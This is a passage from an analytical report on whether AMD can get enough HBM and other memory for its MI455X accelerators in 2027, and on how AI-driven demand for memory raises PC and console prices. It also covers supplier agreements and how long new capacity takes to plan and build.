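AMD can spread its packaging over several Taiwanese firms, but only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes. By the end of October 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix had settled their HBM sales for 2027. AMD's accelerator output in 2027 therefore depends heavily on what it had already agreed with them.

### How memory makers build a stack

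HBM starts as DRAM dies on a wafer, like a PC's memory. The memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes through each die and fills them with metal. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals vertically through the silicon. The maker then grinds the dies thinner than a human hair, stacks eight or twelve of them, and bonds them together. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4-nanometre process, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC.

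An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module. Slides that AMD (2026) published in July list the MI455X with 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and a memory bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes a second. A typical 12-layer stack holds 36 gigabytes, so each MI455X needs 12 stacks, compared with eight for each accelerator in the imaginary year.

### Why accelerators need fast memory

The MI455X can do 40,000 trillion low-precision calculations a second, while its memory delivers 23.3 trillion bytes a second. To run at full speed, the chip has to do about 1,700 calculations for every byte it reads.

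Keeping the processor busy is hard when a model writes text. For each new token, the accelerator reads the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and does one multiplication and one addition with each. If each weight takes up half a byte, that is four calculations per byte. With a single user, the processor would be working about 0.2% of the time and waiting for memory the rest.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once. If 100 people are waiting for their next token, the accelerator can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which keeps the processor busy about 23% of the time. But the accelerator has to store data on every conversation, so serving more users takes more memory, and AMD's customers want HBM with high capacity as well as high speed.

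Ordinary DRAM would be far too slow for these accelerators. An AMD Turin server CPU gets about 0.6 terabytes a second from it, roughly a fortieth of what the MI455X gets from HBM4.

### Why HBM uses more wafers than ordinary DRAM

Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, said in June that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation (S&P Global, 2026).

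The vias and circuits for HBM's many data lines take up space that could hold memory cells, so an HBM die is larger than an ordinary die of the same capacity. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer or bond can ruin the whole stack.

As an invented example, suppose an HBM die takes up twice the area of an ordinary one, and each of the 12 layers has a 96% chance of surviving the process. Only 61% of the stacks would work (0.96¹²), so each usable gigabyte would need 3.3 times as much wafer area as ordinary memory (2 ÷ 0.61). If each layer's chance rose to 99%, that figure would fall to about 2.3. Better yields can therefore add a good deal of HBM without a new factory. SK Hynix's HBM4 yields have beaten its plan, and the company has raised its target, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026).

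At Micron's ratio, making the 432 gigabytes of memory in one MI455X takes as much wafer capacity as making about 1.3 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for some 80 PCs with 16 gigabytes each.

The next generations of high-bandwidth memory will probably be harder to make. Samsung told investors that HBM4E and HBM5 have larger dies and need more steps to lay down metal wiring, both of which limit supply. AMD plans to use HBM4E in the MI500.

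### How much HBM AMD needs

The table multiplies the MI455X's memory by the quantities in earlier sections, again assuming two kilowatts per accelerator.

| | Accelerators | HBM | Stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Helios rack | 72 | 31 terabytes | 864 |
| Output in the imaginary year | 100,000 | 43 petabytes | 1.2 million |
| Anthropic's first gigawatt | 500,000 | 216 petabytes | 6 million |
| An analyst's estimate for 2027 (3 gigawatts) | 1.5 million | 648 petabytes | 18 million |

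(A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, or a million gigabytes.)

Memory makers do not publish their HBM output in bytes, but their sales forecasts allow a rough comparison. In December 2025, Micron expected the world's HBM market to grow by about 40% a year, from $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, according to MarketBeat (2025). At that rate, the market would reach about $69 billion in 2027, enough to buy about 4,600 petabytes at an assumed average price of $15 a gigabyte.

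On this estimate, 100,000 accelerators would need a little under 1% of the world's HBM in 2027, and 1.5 million would need 14%. The 14% would fall to 9% if Micron's forecast was based on a price of $10 a gigabyte, and rise to 19% if it was based on $20. HBM prices have risen since Micron made its forecast, so the market will probably be larger in dollars than it forecast, but not necessarily in bytes.

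A share of around 14% seems attainable for Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, but the rapid growth in AMD's needs is a greater difficulty. The older MI350 series has 288 gigabytes per accelerator, so if AMD doubled its output while moving entirely from the MI350 to the MI455X, it would need three times as much HBM. If world HBM output grew by 40%, AMD's share would have to more than double (3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.1). The actual increase will be smaller because AMD already shipped some MI455X accelerators in 2026.

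AMD's design adds to the difficulty because its Helios rack has 50% more HBM than Vera Rubin, Nvidia's competing rack, according to AMD's slides. The extra memory lets a customer fit a larger model or more users on each accelerator, but two AMD accelerators need as much HBM as three of Nvidia's. In a shortage, AMD has to earn more from each accelerator to make up for the extra memory it uses.

### What Su said about memory in October

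Some headlines made Su's remarks on memory sound more alarming than they were. SETN, reporting on her visit to Taipei, claimed in its headline that she had confirmed memory was far too scarce. According to the article, she said AMD was working closely with TSMC and other partners to secure both production capacity and memory supply.

The next day in Seoul, she praised the two Korean suppliers' HBM4 support. Neither remark amounts to a warning that AMD will run short of HBM in 2027. Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, was much more direct about the industry's memory shortage at the UBS conference two months later.

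### AMD and Samsung

In March 2026, Su had dinner in Seoul with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, and signed a memorandum of understanding with Jun Young-hyun, the head of its chip division. 권 and 황 report that Samsung was to supply HBM4 for the MI455X, and that the companies would explore working together on server DRAM and chip manufacturing.

A memorandum of understanding usually sets out what the parties intend to do and leaves the amounts and prices to a later contract. AMD and Samsung were still working on that contract four months later, although IT之家's *内存持续短缺之际，AMD CEO苏姿丰将与三星芯片部门负责人会面* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the memorandum as a supply agreement. Zafar (2026), in *AMD Turns to Samsung for HBM4 Memory*, quotes Su as saying in July that the deal was "almost there". DIGITIMES's *超微與三星HBM4大單即將落地* (2026) likewise reported that the formal HBM4 contract was close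 to its final stage.

AMD was putting its Helios racks into full production that month. It was presumably already buying HBM4 on shorter-term orders, since the racks began shipping in the third quarter.

Su and Jun met on 7 October for the second time that year. Samsung was already part of the MI455X's supply chain, and *리사 수, 전영현과 전격 회동···HBM·파운드리 협력 넓히나* (고, 2026) suggested that extra deliveries and a long-term agreement might follow. The guest list suggests that memory was the main subject. Kim Jae-joon, who handles Samsung's HBM and server DRAM customers, met Su in the lobby, while the head of Samsung's foundry business reportedly missed the dinner. Tom's Hardware, citing Chosun Biz, also reported that Su had come to secure more HBM. Afterwards she called Samsung a great partner but gave no details of any contract.

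On 29 October, Samsung told investors that it had signed long-term agreements with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. Five days later, AMD said that it had long-term agreements with some of its memory suppliers. Neither company named the other. 박 infers from the spring meetings that Samsung is AMD's largest memory supplier, and reports that it supplies a considerable amount of AMD's HBM4 as well as ordinary DRAM.

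This inference is reasonable, and the contract Su described in July may well be one of those agreements. But the public evidence doesn't show whether AMD and Samsung signed it, how much HBM it covers or how long it lasts. The shipments are firmer evidence, because AMD could not have delivered Helios racks without a supply of HBM4.

### AMD, SK Hynix and Micron

Su also met Kwak Noh-jung of SK Hynix on 7 October (윤 and 임, 2026, *AMD 리사 수, 삼성전자-SK하이닉스 반도체 수장 만나..AI 협력 행보 강화*). She spent less time with him than she did at Samsung. A likely reason, according to 권 and 황, is that a large share of SK Hynix's HBM goes to Nvidia, while Samsung is trying to win several customers, including AMD.

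SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the world's main cloud companies. It hasn't published the full list, which may include AMD. SK Hynix supplies HBM4 for the MI455X, but there is no public information on whether SK Hynix or Samsung supplies more.

AMD may benefit from Samsung's recent recovery in HBM. 권 and 박 report that the research firm Bernstein estimated Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter and made up 60% of its HBM sales. AMD has a better chance of raising its share if a supplier that depends less on Nvidia is growing this fast.

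Micron seems to matter less for the MI455X. It supplied the previous generation of HBM for the MI350 series, but when Su discussed HBM4 in Seoul, she named only the two Korean companies. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin in March 2026 and was increasing production about twice as fast as it had for the previous generation. Nvidia's purchases from Micron might leave more Korean HBM for AMD, unless Nvidia wants that too.

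### How much of 2027 the memory makers have sold

The Korean companies reported their latest results at the end of October. The figures for Micron date from June and come from S&P Global and 杨's *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO*.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM supply | Sold out for 2027 | Volumes and prices for 2027 agreed with main customers | Fully allocated in June |
| Long-term agreements for memory of all kinds | 10 signed, 10 in negotiation | 14 signed, covering over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | 16 signed, covering about 20% of DRAM capacity to 2030 |
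| Expected shortage | Continues in 2028 | Continues until 2030 | Continues beyond 2027, with supply improving gradually in 2028 |

SK Hynix also said that it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, but 박 (2026) explains in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* that this includes purchases customers are still discussing as well as signed agreements. The signed agreements cover a little over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix plans to keep the share at about that level so that it can adjust the rest to the market.

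SK Hynix has already agreed 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers. Samsung has sold its whole 2027 supply and is still receiving requests for more. An accelerator designer that asked either company for a large extra order in November was probably too late, unless another customer gave up some of its supply.

AMD told investors on 3 November that it saw room to secure more parts for 2027. It was referring to its supplies in general, and the claim is more plausible for packaging than for HBM.

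### What AMD may have to pay

Memory makers can charge high prices in this market. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter, 80% of its revenue (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026).

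Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix published its HBM prices for 2027. Samsung said it had reached its target level. SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company's terms reflected the higher value of HBM4 and would considerably narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*).

A higher price for HBM would narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM only if HBM had been the less profitable product. That is plausible, because HBM uses more wafers per gigabyte. If ordinary DRAM sold for $8 a gigabyte, HBM would have to sell for at least $24 to match its revenue per wafer, even before the extra cost of stacking. The shortage of ordinary DRAM therefore pushes up the price of HBM, because memory makers have little reason to make HBM if they can earn more from PC and server memory.

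If the price AMD pays for high-bandwidth memory rose from $15 to $24 a gigabyte, the memory in one MI455X would go from about $6,500 to $10,400. AMD's estimate of the OpenAI deal implies revenue of roughly $34,000 per accelerator, so at a 55% gross margin each would cost AMD about $15,300. Absorbing the whole $3,900 increase would reduce that margin to 44%, which explains why AMD is talking to large cloud companies and other customers about sharing the cost. AMD also has a reason to accept the higher prices, because it could not finish the accelerators without the memory and would still make a good profit on each one.

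### New HBM capacity

Most of the growth in HBM supply in 2027 will have to come from factories that already exist or are close to opening. SK Hynix expects its M15X factory in Cheongju to reach full capacity at the end of 2026 and stay there throughout 2027. It is also preparing its first factory in Yongin and expects to spend significantly more on new capacity in 2027 than in 2026, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026).

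Samsung planned to spend 76.8 trillion won on its chip business in 2026, 91% of its total capital spending. It will begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half. Micron expected a new plant in Singapore to contribute to its HBM supply from 2027, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). But that plant assembles and tests HBM, so it will add to supply only if Micron also has enough DRAM wafers.

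SK Hynix warned investors that more factories don't automatically mean more supply, because HBM takes up a growing part of production and newer processes are harder to run. The company is also wary of building too much, so it is putting up new factory shells early but will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This lowers the risk of another glut but makes the company slower to respond if demand stays high.

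### Shorter stacks

Some customers are switching to HBM stacks with fewer layers. SK Hynix told investors that these customers wanted to build more accelerators from the same amount of memory, and that this showed how far demand exceeded supply. It did not name them, but media reports say Nvidia is moving part of its HBM4 from 12 layers to eight.

Eight-layer stacks could also benefit AMD, because the same number of DRAM dies would supply 50% more accelerators. The 1.2 million stacks in 100,000 MI455X accelerators contain 14.4 million DRAM dies, which would make 1.8 million eight-layer stacks, enough for 150,000 accelerators. Each accelerator would have 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 432, but the memory could be just as fast, because the number of data lines depends on the number of stacks. However, the memory makers would need 50% more base dies, and AMD would give up much of the extra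 memory capacity it advertises.

HBM4E should reduce the capacity lost in this compromise, because each die can hold more. If a die holds four gigabytes instead of three, an eight-layer stack holds 32 gigabytes, only 11% less than a 12-layer stack of HBM4. SK Hynix has allowed for such a switch in its supply plans. AMD would need time to test the new memory with its accelerators before switching. Customers that have planned around 432 gigabytes might also object.

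### Whether 2027 will be tighter than 2026

In June 2026, several suppliers predicted that the memory shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026. They also said the big cloud companies had already taken all the long-term agreements available for 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *CSP巨擘搶完2027記憶體LTA產能 AI動能再鎖定至2028* (2026).

The prediction of a shortage has held up well so far. In October, Samsung forecast that AI-driven demand would exceed the industry's supply by far more in 2027 than in 2026. SK Hynix said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. It expected total DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027 and the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow by over 60%.

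All of this comes from companies that profit when buyers fear a shortage. Duplicate requests may also inflate the total, since a customer that needs 100 stacks might ask each of the three makers for 70. The agreements are better evidence because some require buyers to pay in advance. Micron expected to receive about $18 billion in cash deposits under the 16 agreements it had signed by June, and SK Hynix also takes deposits. Customers would be unlikely to pay these sums if they expected memory to be plentiful a year later.

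The cloud companies had not taken every agreement. Micron announced its 16 agreements later in June, after the cloud companies had supposedly bought everything. Those agreements covered only a fifth of its DRAM and included customers in the consumer and car markets. *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027* (Li, 2026) describes them as part of a new long-term supply model, and *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a similar change at SK Hynix. In late October, Samsung was still negotiating with ten customers, and SK Hynix was still discussing extensions with some of its customers. Samsung's buyers included carmakers and makers of phones and network equipment.

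Agreements between cloud companies and memory makers may reduce AMD's HBM supply only indirectly. Google and Amazon need HBM for their own accelerators, but a cloud company that buys finished accelerators from AMD mainly needs ordinary DRAM and flash storage for its servers. Its agreements still compete with AMD's for wafers, because memory makers can make ordinary DRAM and HBM on many of the same production lines.

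## Memory for PCs and the objection from PC buyers

PCs and games consoles need DRAM from those same production lines, so people who buy them have reason to be wary of AMD's pledge. The day after Su spoke in Taipei, Darren Allan wrote in TechRadar's *AMD CEO vows to 'substantially increase' chip supply in 2027* that her promise was not good news for laptop or console prices. He pointed out that she was talking about chips for data centres. He thought the promise was, if anything, bad news for Ryzen and Radeon, AMD's PC processors and graphics cards, because it underlined the company's commitment to AI.

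Buyers were already paying more and getting less. In October, TechSpot reported that the American retailer GameStop was selling refurbished PlayStation 5 Pro consoles for about $1,400, twice the launch price of a new one. The release of the game Grand Theft Auto VI, due the next month, probably contributed to the high price. HP had introduced a budget laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, about half of what cheap machines used to have.

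Apple had raised prices by June because of higher costs, according to DIGITIMES's *AI巨頭搶空產能、地緣政治設限* (2026). In early August, customers ordering some versions of the MacBook Air, Apple's best-selling laptop, also had to wait until the end of the month or even past September, according to DIGITIMES's *記憶體荒延燒MacBook Air缺貨 揭開全球PC市場困境* (2026).

### What Su and Papermaster said

In her reported remarks in October, Su made no promise about memory for PCs. In Seoul, where she also attended an event for gamers, she said that "memory is overall supply-constrained", according to MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026). "Overall" presumably includes PC memory, but her meetings there were about HBM and AI.

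Her view of the PC market grew gloomier during 2026. Early in the year, TechRadar reported, she expected the market to shrink a little but AMD's PC business to grow by concentrating on business customers and expensive machines. In November she told Yahoo Finance that AMD was a "data center first" company and predicted that PC sales would fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. TechRadar's *'AMD was a lot of people's last hope'* describes gamers who felt that AMD was abandoning them.

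Papermaster, the technology chief, said at the UBS conference on 1 December that AMD remained "very committed to the client market", meaning PCs. AMD's revenue from PCs had grown by 7% in a year, but he expected the memory crisis to reduce sales across almost the whole range in 2027, with AMD shipping fewer processors. Because AMD could shift supply between products, he added, "that is going to free up more memory for server". TechPowerUp's *AMD CTO Calls Weaker PC Demand Good News for Server Memory Supply* gives the passage in full.

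DIGITIMES's *超微估2027年消費級處理器出貨逐季減 PC市場承壓、AI伺服器受惠* (2026) reports that he expects shipments to fall in every quarter of 2027. His own words, "a sequential decline and a unit decline next year", could also mean only that 2027 will be worse than 2026.

The remark drew criticism. The headline of Allan (2026) quotes a typical response, *'Corporate leadership is completely detached from the reality of consumers'*, and the article's summary says that Papermaster could have put it more thoughtfully. TechPowerUp compared him with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had argued more bluntly that home PCs waste the world's limited DRAM.

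Papermaster was telling investors where AMD might find memory for its servers, and he presented the fall in PC sales as a loss with one benefit. But he also conceded an important point to the critics. In an ordinary market, people who put off buying a PC help bring memory prices down, but if the memory PC makers don't use goes to servers, waiting lowers the price much less.

### How AI demand makes a laptop dearer

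Memory makers have a fixed number of wafers in the short run, and they give more of them to the products that earn the most, currently HBM and server memory. If a company moves 20 of every 100 wafers it uses for PC memory to HBM, it makes 20% less PC memory. HBM needs more than three times the wafer area per gigabyte, so the company gains less than one gigabyte of HBM for every three gigabytes of PC memory it gives up.

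Computer makers then compete for what is left, and they are in a weaker position than cloud companies with long-term agreements. Joseph Hsu, chairman of the Taiwanese gaming PC maker MSI, said in June that memory makers told him only month by month how much they could deliver. This made it hard for him to quote prices to business customers, according to TechNews' *微星徐祥：記憶體供貨能見度僅一個月，PC 漲價效應第三季見真章* (2026).

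When memory prices rise, a PC maker can raise its own prices or install less memory. In a hypothetical example, a $600 laptop contains 16 gigabytes of memory that cost the maker $50. If memory prices triple, the same 16 gigabytes cost $150, so the maker has to charge $700 to earn the same profit. With 8 gigabytes it can charge $625, but the customer still pays $25 more for a laptop with half the memory.

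Some customers decide to keep their old machines. Hsu said that consumers were already holding back and that sales of parts to people who build their own PCs were poor. When a customer doesn't buy a PC, AMD or Intel loses a processor sale, even if processors are plentiful. Cutting processor prices wouldn't help AMD much, because $30 off a processor doesn't make up for paying $100 more for memory. One of AMD's best-known gaming processors, the Ryzen 7 9800X3D, didn't appear to be scarce in October, when TechSpot was advertising it at a reduced $429 with a free cooler and a game.

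Cheap laptops are affected most, because an extra $100 raises the price of a $600 laptop by 17% and that of a $2,000 laptop by 5%. AMD's focus on business customers and expensive PCs therefore protects its revenue better than it protects buyers with small budgets.

### Memory prices and PC sales

At a briefing during the Computex trade fair in Taipei, IDC, a market research firm, said DRAM prices had risen two to three times. In June, Khan (2026) reported in *AMD Warns DDR5 Prices Won't Return To Normal Until 2028* that DDR5, the current standard for PC memory, was selling at four to five times its usual price. Part of the gap may be because large companies negotiate contract prices with memory makers, while people building PCs at home pay retail prices.

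IDC forecast that PC shipments would fall by 11.3% in 2026. If that forecast is right and the double-digit fall that Su expects in 2027 is exactly 10%, shipments in 2027 would be about 20% lower than in 2025 (0.887 × 0.9 = 0.80).

Graphics cards, which carry their own DRAM, have also soared in price, according to *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026).

Industry executives disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. The most hopeful is Jason Chen, the chairman of Acer. In September he said that PC shortages were easing, with only high-end DDR5 still tight and processors no longer short (Lee, 2026, *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*). Chinese memory makers were adding capacity, and the older DDR4 standard was even in surplus, but contract prices were fluctuating at a high level. He expected PC prices to change by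 5% to 20% in the fourth quarter and to settle in the second half of 2027 at the earliest (上報, 2026, *記憶體真的缺貨？*).

K.S. Pua, who runs the storage company Phison, retorted that only Acer wasn't suffering, 吳 reported for the Taiwanese site NOWnews. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned the same month that the memory shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*). The chairman of Transcend, which sells memory modules, takes a middle view and expects prices to level off for a while (DIGITIMES, *記憶體價格高原期？*).

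Acer buys memory and wants lower prices, while Phison's sales benefit from scarcity, so neither is neutral. Intel's warning is harder to dismiss because Intel sells PC processors and loses business when memory is expensive. Most of the news since September has gone against Chen's view. Memory prices were still climbing in early December, according to DIGITIMES, and Papermaster spoke of a "rising memory crisis".

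### AMD's PC and gaming revenue

AMD's PC and gaming businesses together brought in $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, well under half of what its data centre business brought in. Their combined revenue fell 8%. PC revenue grew 7%, while a TechPowerUp headline put the fall in gaming revenue at 40%. These figures imply about $2.9 billion from PCs and $0.8 billion from gaming.

The growth in PC revenue doesn't mean that AMD sold more processors. If it sold 5% fewer at prices 13% higher, revenue would also have risen by about 7%.

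At the third-quarter rate, PCs and gaming bring in about $15 billion a year. A 20% fall would reduce AMD's 2027 revenue by about $3 billion, or 3% of the $94 billion total its forecast implies. AMD can therefore afford a poor year for PCs, and its managers have little financial reason to secure PC memory at the expense of servers.

Consoles could be a longer-lasting problem. AMD designs the main chips in the current PlayStation and Xbox. 商傳媒's *記憶體短缺推升次世代主機成本* (2026) reports industry rumours that memory and flash storage for the next PlayStation could cost Sony as much as $680 per console, and that Microsoft's next Xbox could cost $1,200 to $1,800 to make. It also cites a *Fortune* report that the Xbox may slip from late 2027 to 2028. If these rumours are right, AMD may have to wait longer for console sales to recover, and high retail prices could make the recovery smaller.

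### Whether weaker PC sales help AMD make accelerators

AMD's consumer products share rather few scarce parts with its newest accelerators.

| AMD product | TSMC process | Advanced packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current desktop Ryzen | 4-nanometre | Only in models with stacked cache | Ordinary DRAM |
| Current Radeon graphics cards | 4-nanometre | None | Graphics DRAM |
| Chips for current consoles | Mostly older processes | None | Graphics DRAM |
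| EPYC Turin | 4-nanometre and N3 | None | Ordinary DRAM |
| EPYC Venice | N2 | EFB | Ordinary DRAM |
| Instinct MI455X | N2 and N3 | CoWoS | HBM4 |

The clearest overlap is between desktop Ryzen and Turin. Many of their processor dies have the same design, so AMD can use surplus PC dies in servers. That helps with the shortage of server CPUs but doesn't increase the supply of N2 wafers, CoWoS capacity or HBM4, which the MI455X requires. If PC demand stayed weak, TSMC might convert more of its 5-nanometre lines, which can also make 4-nanometre chips, to N3, although Nvidia and others want those wafers too. The overlap would grow if AMD made its next PC processors on N2, because laptops and Venice servers would then need the same wafers.

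Memory is more complicated, partly because AMD doesn't buy most of the DRAM that goes into PCs. PC makers such as Acer and HP buy it, or people building their own machines do. AMD does buy some ordinary DRAM, including from Samsung, and can redirect that. But most of the memory Papermaster was talking about belongs to the memory makers, who will sell it to whichever customer pays the most.

If the world buys 250 million PCs in 2026, each with 16 gigabytes of DRAM, and sales fall by 10% in 2027, the drop would free roughly 400 petabytes of DRAM. That is enough for 400,000 servers with a terabyte each. PC and server modules use similar DRAM dies, so memory makers can switch between them fairly quickly.

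Turning the same capacity into HBM is much harder. Micron's figures imply a ratio of 80 PCs to one MI455X, so the capacity would support about 310,000 accelerators across the industry. If AMD got 14% of that HBM, its estimated share of the 2027 market, it could make about 44,000 more accelerators, adding only 3% to the 1.5 million in the 3-gigawatt estimate. Even that is optimistic for 2027, because memory makers would also need extra stacking capacity.

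So Papermaster was probably right about servers, but his remark shouldn't be applied to accelerators. The extra DRAM is still useful to AMD because limited memory could slow server market growth, as EconoTimes reported from the same conference, and because Helios racks need ordinary DRAM too.

AMD is also trying to make servers work with less DRAM. In 2026 it bought MEXT, whose software moves rarely used data from DRAM to cheaper flash storage and predicts when to bring it back. *AMD is running over 100 servers at 50% DRAM capacity with MEXT* (Roach, 2026) reports that AMD says these servers keep 95% of their performance in certain applications. AMD plans to extend this to 2,000 of its servers in 2027. If each would otherwise have a terabyte of DRAM, AMD would save one petabyte, enough for about 60,000 PCs. The effect on the market would be tiny unless large cloud companies also adopted the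 software. Flash is also getting more expensive, and IDC put the price increase for business solid-state drives at 50% to 100%.

### How much memory AMD's accelerators take from PCs

The critics have a stronger case when accelerators are converted into an equivalent number of PCs. At 80 PCs per accelerator, the HBM for 1.5 million MI455X accelerators would use as much wafer capacity as the memory for 120 million PCs, nearly half of the 250 million assumed above. Some of that use isn't new, because AMD already used a good deal of HBM in 2026, but the total is easily large enough to matter to PC buyers.

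PC buyers wouldn't necessarily get the memory freed up if AMD sold fewer accelerators. HBM is so scarce that Nvidia or Google would probably take AMD's share. PC buyers are losing memory to the combined demand of AI companies, and AMD's pledge mainly affects which accelerators those companies install. PC memory will become much cheaper only if AI spending slows or memory makers add capacity faster than AI companies can use it.

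### What AMD will still sell to consumers

AMD has never said it will give up consumer processors, as IT之家's *AMD预测2027年消费者业务下滑，正好优先保障服务器内存供应* (2026) points out. But Papermaster committed to PCs without giving a quantity, and his only forecast was for fewer units. Su's promise to increase supply substantially doesn't assure people who want a Ryzen laptop or a Radeon card that more will be available in 2027, or that they will be cheaper.

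Processors themselves may be fairly easy to find if Chen is right that the processor shortage has ended. People who build their own PCs can avoid DDR5 by choosing an older Ryzen model that works with DDR4. Khan reported in June that high prices were already pushing buyers towards DDR4, and AMD expected DDR5 to stay expensive until 2028.

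## Planning supply three to five years ahead

Su told reporters in Taipei that AMD was now planning three to five years ahead, which takes its plans to between late 2029 and late 2031. The best source is the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried. Reuters paraphrased the remark, placed it right after her comment on advanced wafers, and gave no earlier planning period for comparison.

Other accounts of Su's trip add that AMD used to plan one or two years ahead. Wedelek, citing the hardware site TechPowerUp, gives both the old and new figures but describes them as the time AMD needs to bring products into production. That is almost certainly a misunderstanding, since AMD introduces a new generation of accelerators about once a year. The 三立新聞網 headline *記憶體太缺！「她」認證：須提早5年規劃產能* omits the three-year figure and reports Su as confirming that companies must plan capacity five years ahead.

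Other companies were also looking further ahead. In June, Taiwan's three leading substrate makers could see orders two to three years out, according to *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* (Wang, 2026). By August, Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies had reserved substrate capacity through 2028 and were pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030, according to *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026).

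### What AMD can commit to so early

A supply plan does not commit AMD to anything by itself, but it starts to cost money when a supplier asks AMD to help pay to build what the plan requires.

AMD can't order particular chips for 2031, because it hasn't designed them yet. It can reserve substrate area, gigabytes of memory, time on packaging and testing machines, or wafers from a family of processes. Even then, it risks reserving the wrong technology. For example, a company that reserves a lot of CoWoS capacity in 2026 may find by 2030 that it would have preferred panel-level packaging.

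Forecasting errors also grow quickly with time. Suppose a company prepares for sales to grow by 60% a year, but they grow by 30%. After one year it has 23% more capacity than it needs (1.6 ÷ 1.3 = 1.23). After four years it has more than twice as much as it needs (1.6⁴ ÷ 1.3⁴ = 2.3). If it had instead prepared for 30% growth and sales had grown by 60%, after four years it would have less than half the capacity it needed.

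### How long new capacity takes to build

These are rough times from a firm decision to useful output.

| New capacity | Example | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | TSMC in Arizona and Japan | 3 to 5 years |
| Memory factory | SK Hynix's M15X | 2 to 3 years |
| Packaging plant | SPIL's plant in Douliu | 2 years |
| Machines in an existing packaging building | CoWoS machines | 1 year |
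| Substrate plant | Ibiden's expansion in Ono | 2 years |
| Substrate lines at an existing site | Unimicron's Guangfu plant | Over 6 months to first output, nearly 2 years to full output |

TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. DIGITIMES's *魏哲家涕淚終緩 台積電美國廠P2、P3、AP1進機時程首曝光* (2026) reports that Wei, TSMC's chairman, once described the construction in terms of snot and tears. TSMC's finance chief told DIGITIMES in July that the company still has trouble finding enough construction workers in Arizona. Its first factory in Japan was quicker, taking about three years from announcement to production.

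A finished factory building does not add chip supply immediately. TSMC will need most of a year to install and adjust the equipment in its second Arizona factory.

A slump can delay new memory supply, as it did at SK Hynix's M15X factory. The company announced the factory in 2022, paused construction in 2023 when memory prices collapsed, and restarted it in April 2024. It expects full capacity at the end of 2026, about two years and eight months after the restart. Without the pause, M15X might have been making HBM well before the current shortage became so severe.

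Packaging and substrate capacity takes less time to add, mainly because companies can often install new machines in existing buildings. The time for Unimicron is slightly understated because it is measured from Nvidia's announcement in October 2026 and excludes earlier work on the site.

### Which decisions can still change 2027

An accelerator that AMD ships on the last day of 2027 must enter packaging by early November. If its wafers take four months to process, TSMC must start them by early July. TSMC therefore needs the production lines for AMD's 2027 chips running by mid-2027, and it must have ordered most of the machines before Su made the pledge.

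| Year of output | Decisions from December 2026 onwards that can still make a difference |
|---|---|
| 2027 | How suppliers divide existing capacity; improvements in yield; packaging machines ordered by about March; HBM stacks with fewer layers |
| 2028 | Machines for existing buildings; new substrate lines; the size of packaging plants already under construction |
| 2029 to 2031 | New factories for chips, memory and substrates |

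AMD's longer planning period can do almost nothing to help it meet its 2027 pledge, because suppliers made the biggest decisions about that year's output between about 2023 and 2025. If reports that AMD planned only one to two years ahead are right, its plans hardly reached 2027 for most of that time. AMD probably did more for its 2027 supply by doubling its purchase commitments in early 2026, in time to claim part of the capacity that suppliers were already building.

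### Who loses money if demand falls

Chip designers have four main ways to persuade a supplier to expand:

- They can share a forecast of what they expect to buy. This gives the supplier information but no protection.
- A long-term agreement obliges the customer to buy a minimum amount, or to pay a penalty for what it doesn't take.
- With a capacity prepayment, the customer usually gets its money back as a discount on later deliveries.
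- In a direct investment, the customer pays for part of the factory, or buys machines and places them at the supplier's site.

The difference matters most when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Take an invented substrate line that costs $1 billion and, when busy, earns $300 million a year after materials and wages. The supplier expects to run it for one customer for five years, but the orders stop after two. The line has earned $600 million by then, so $400 million of its cost is still uncovered. Ignoring interest and anything the supplier could get for the machines, the two companies would share that loss as follows:

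| Arrangement | Supplier loses | Customer loses |
|---|---|---|
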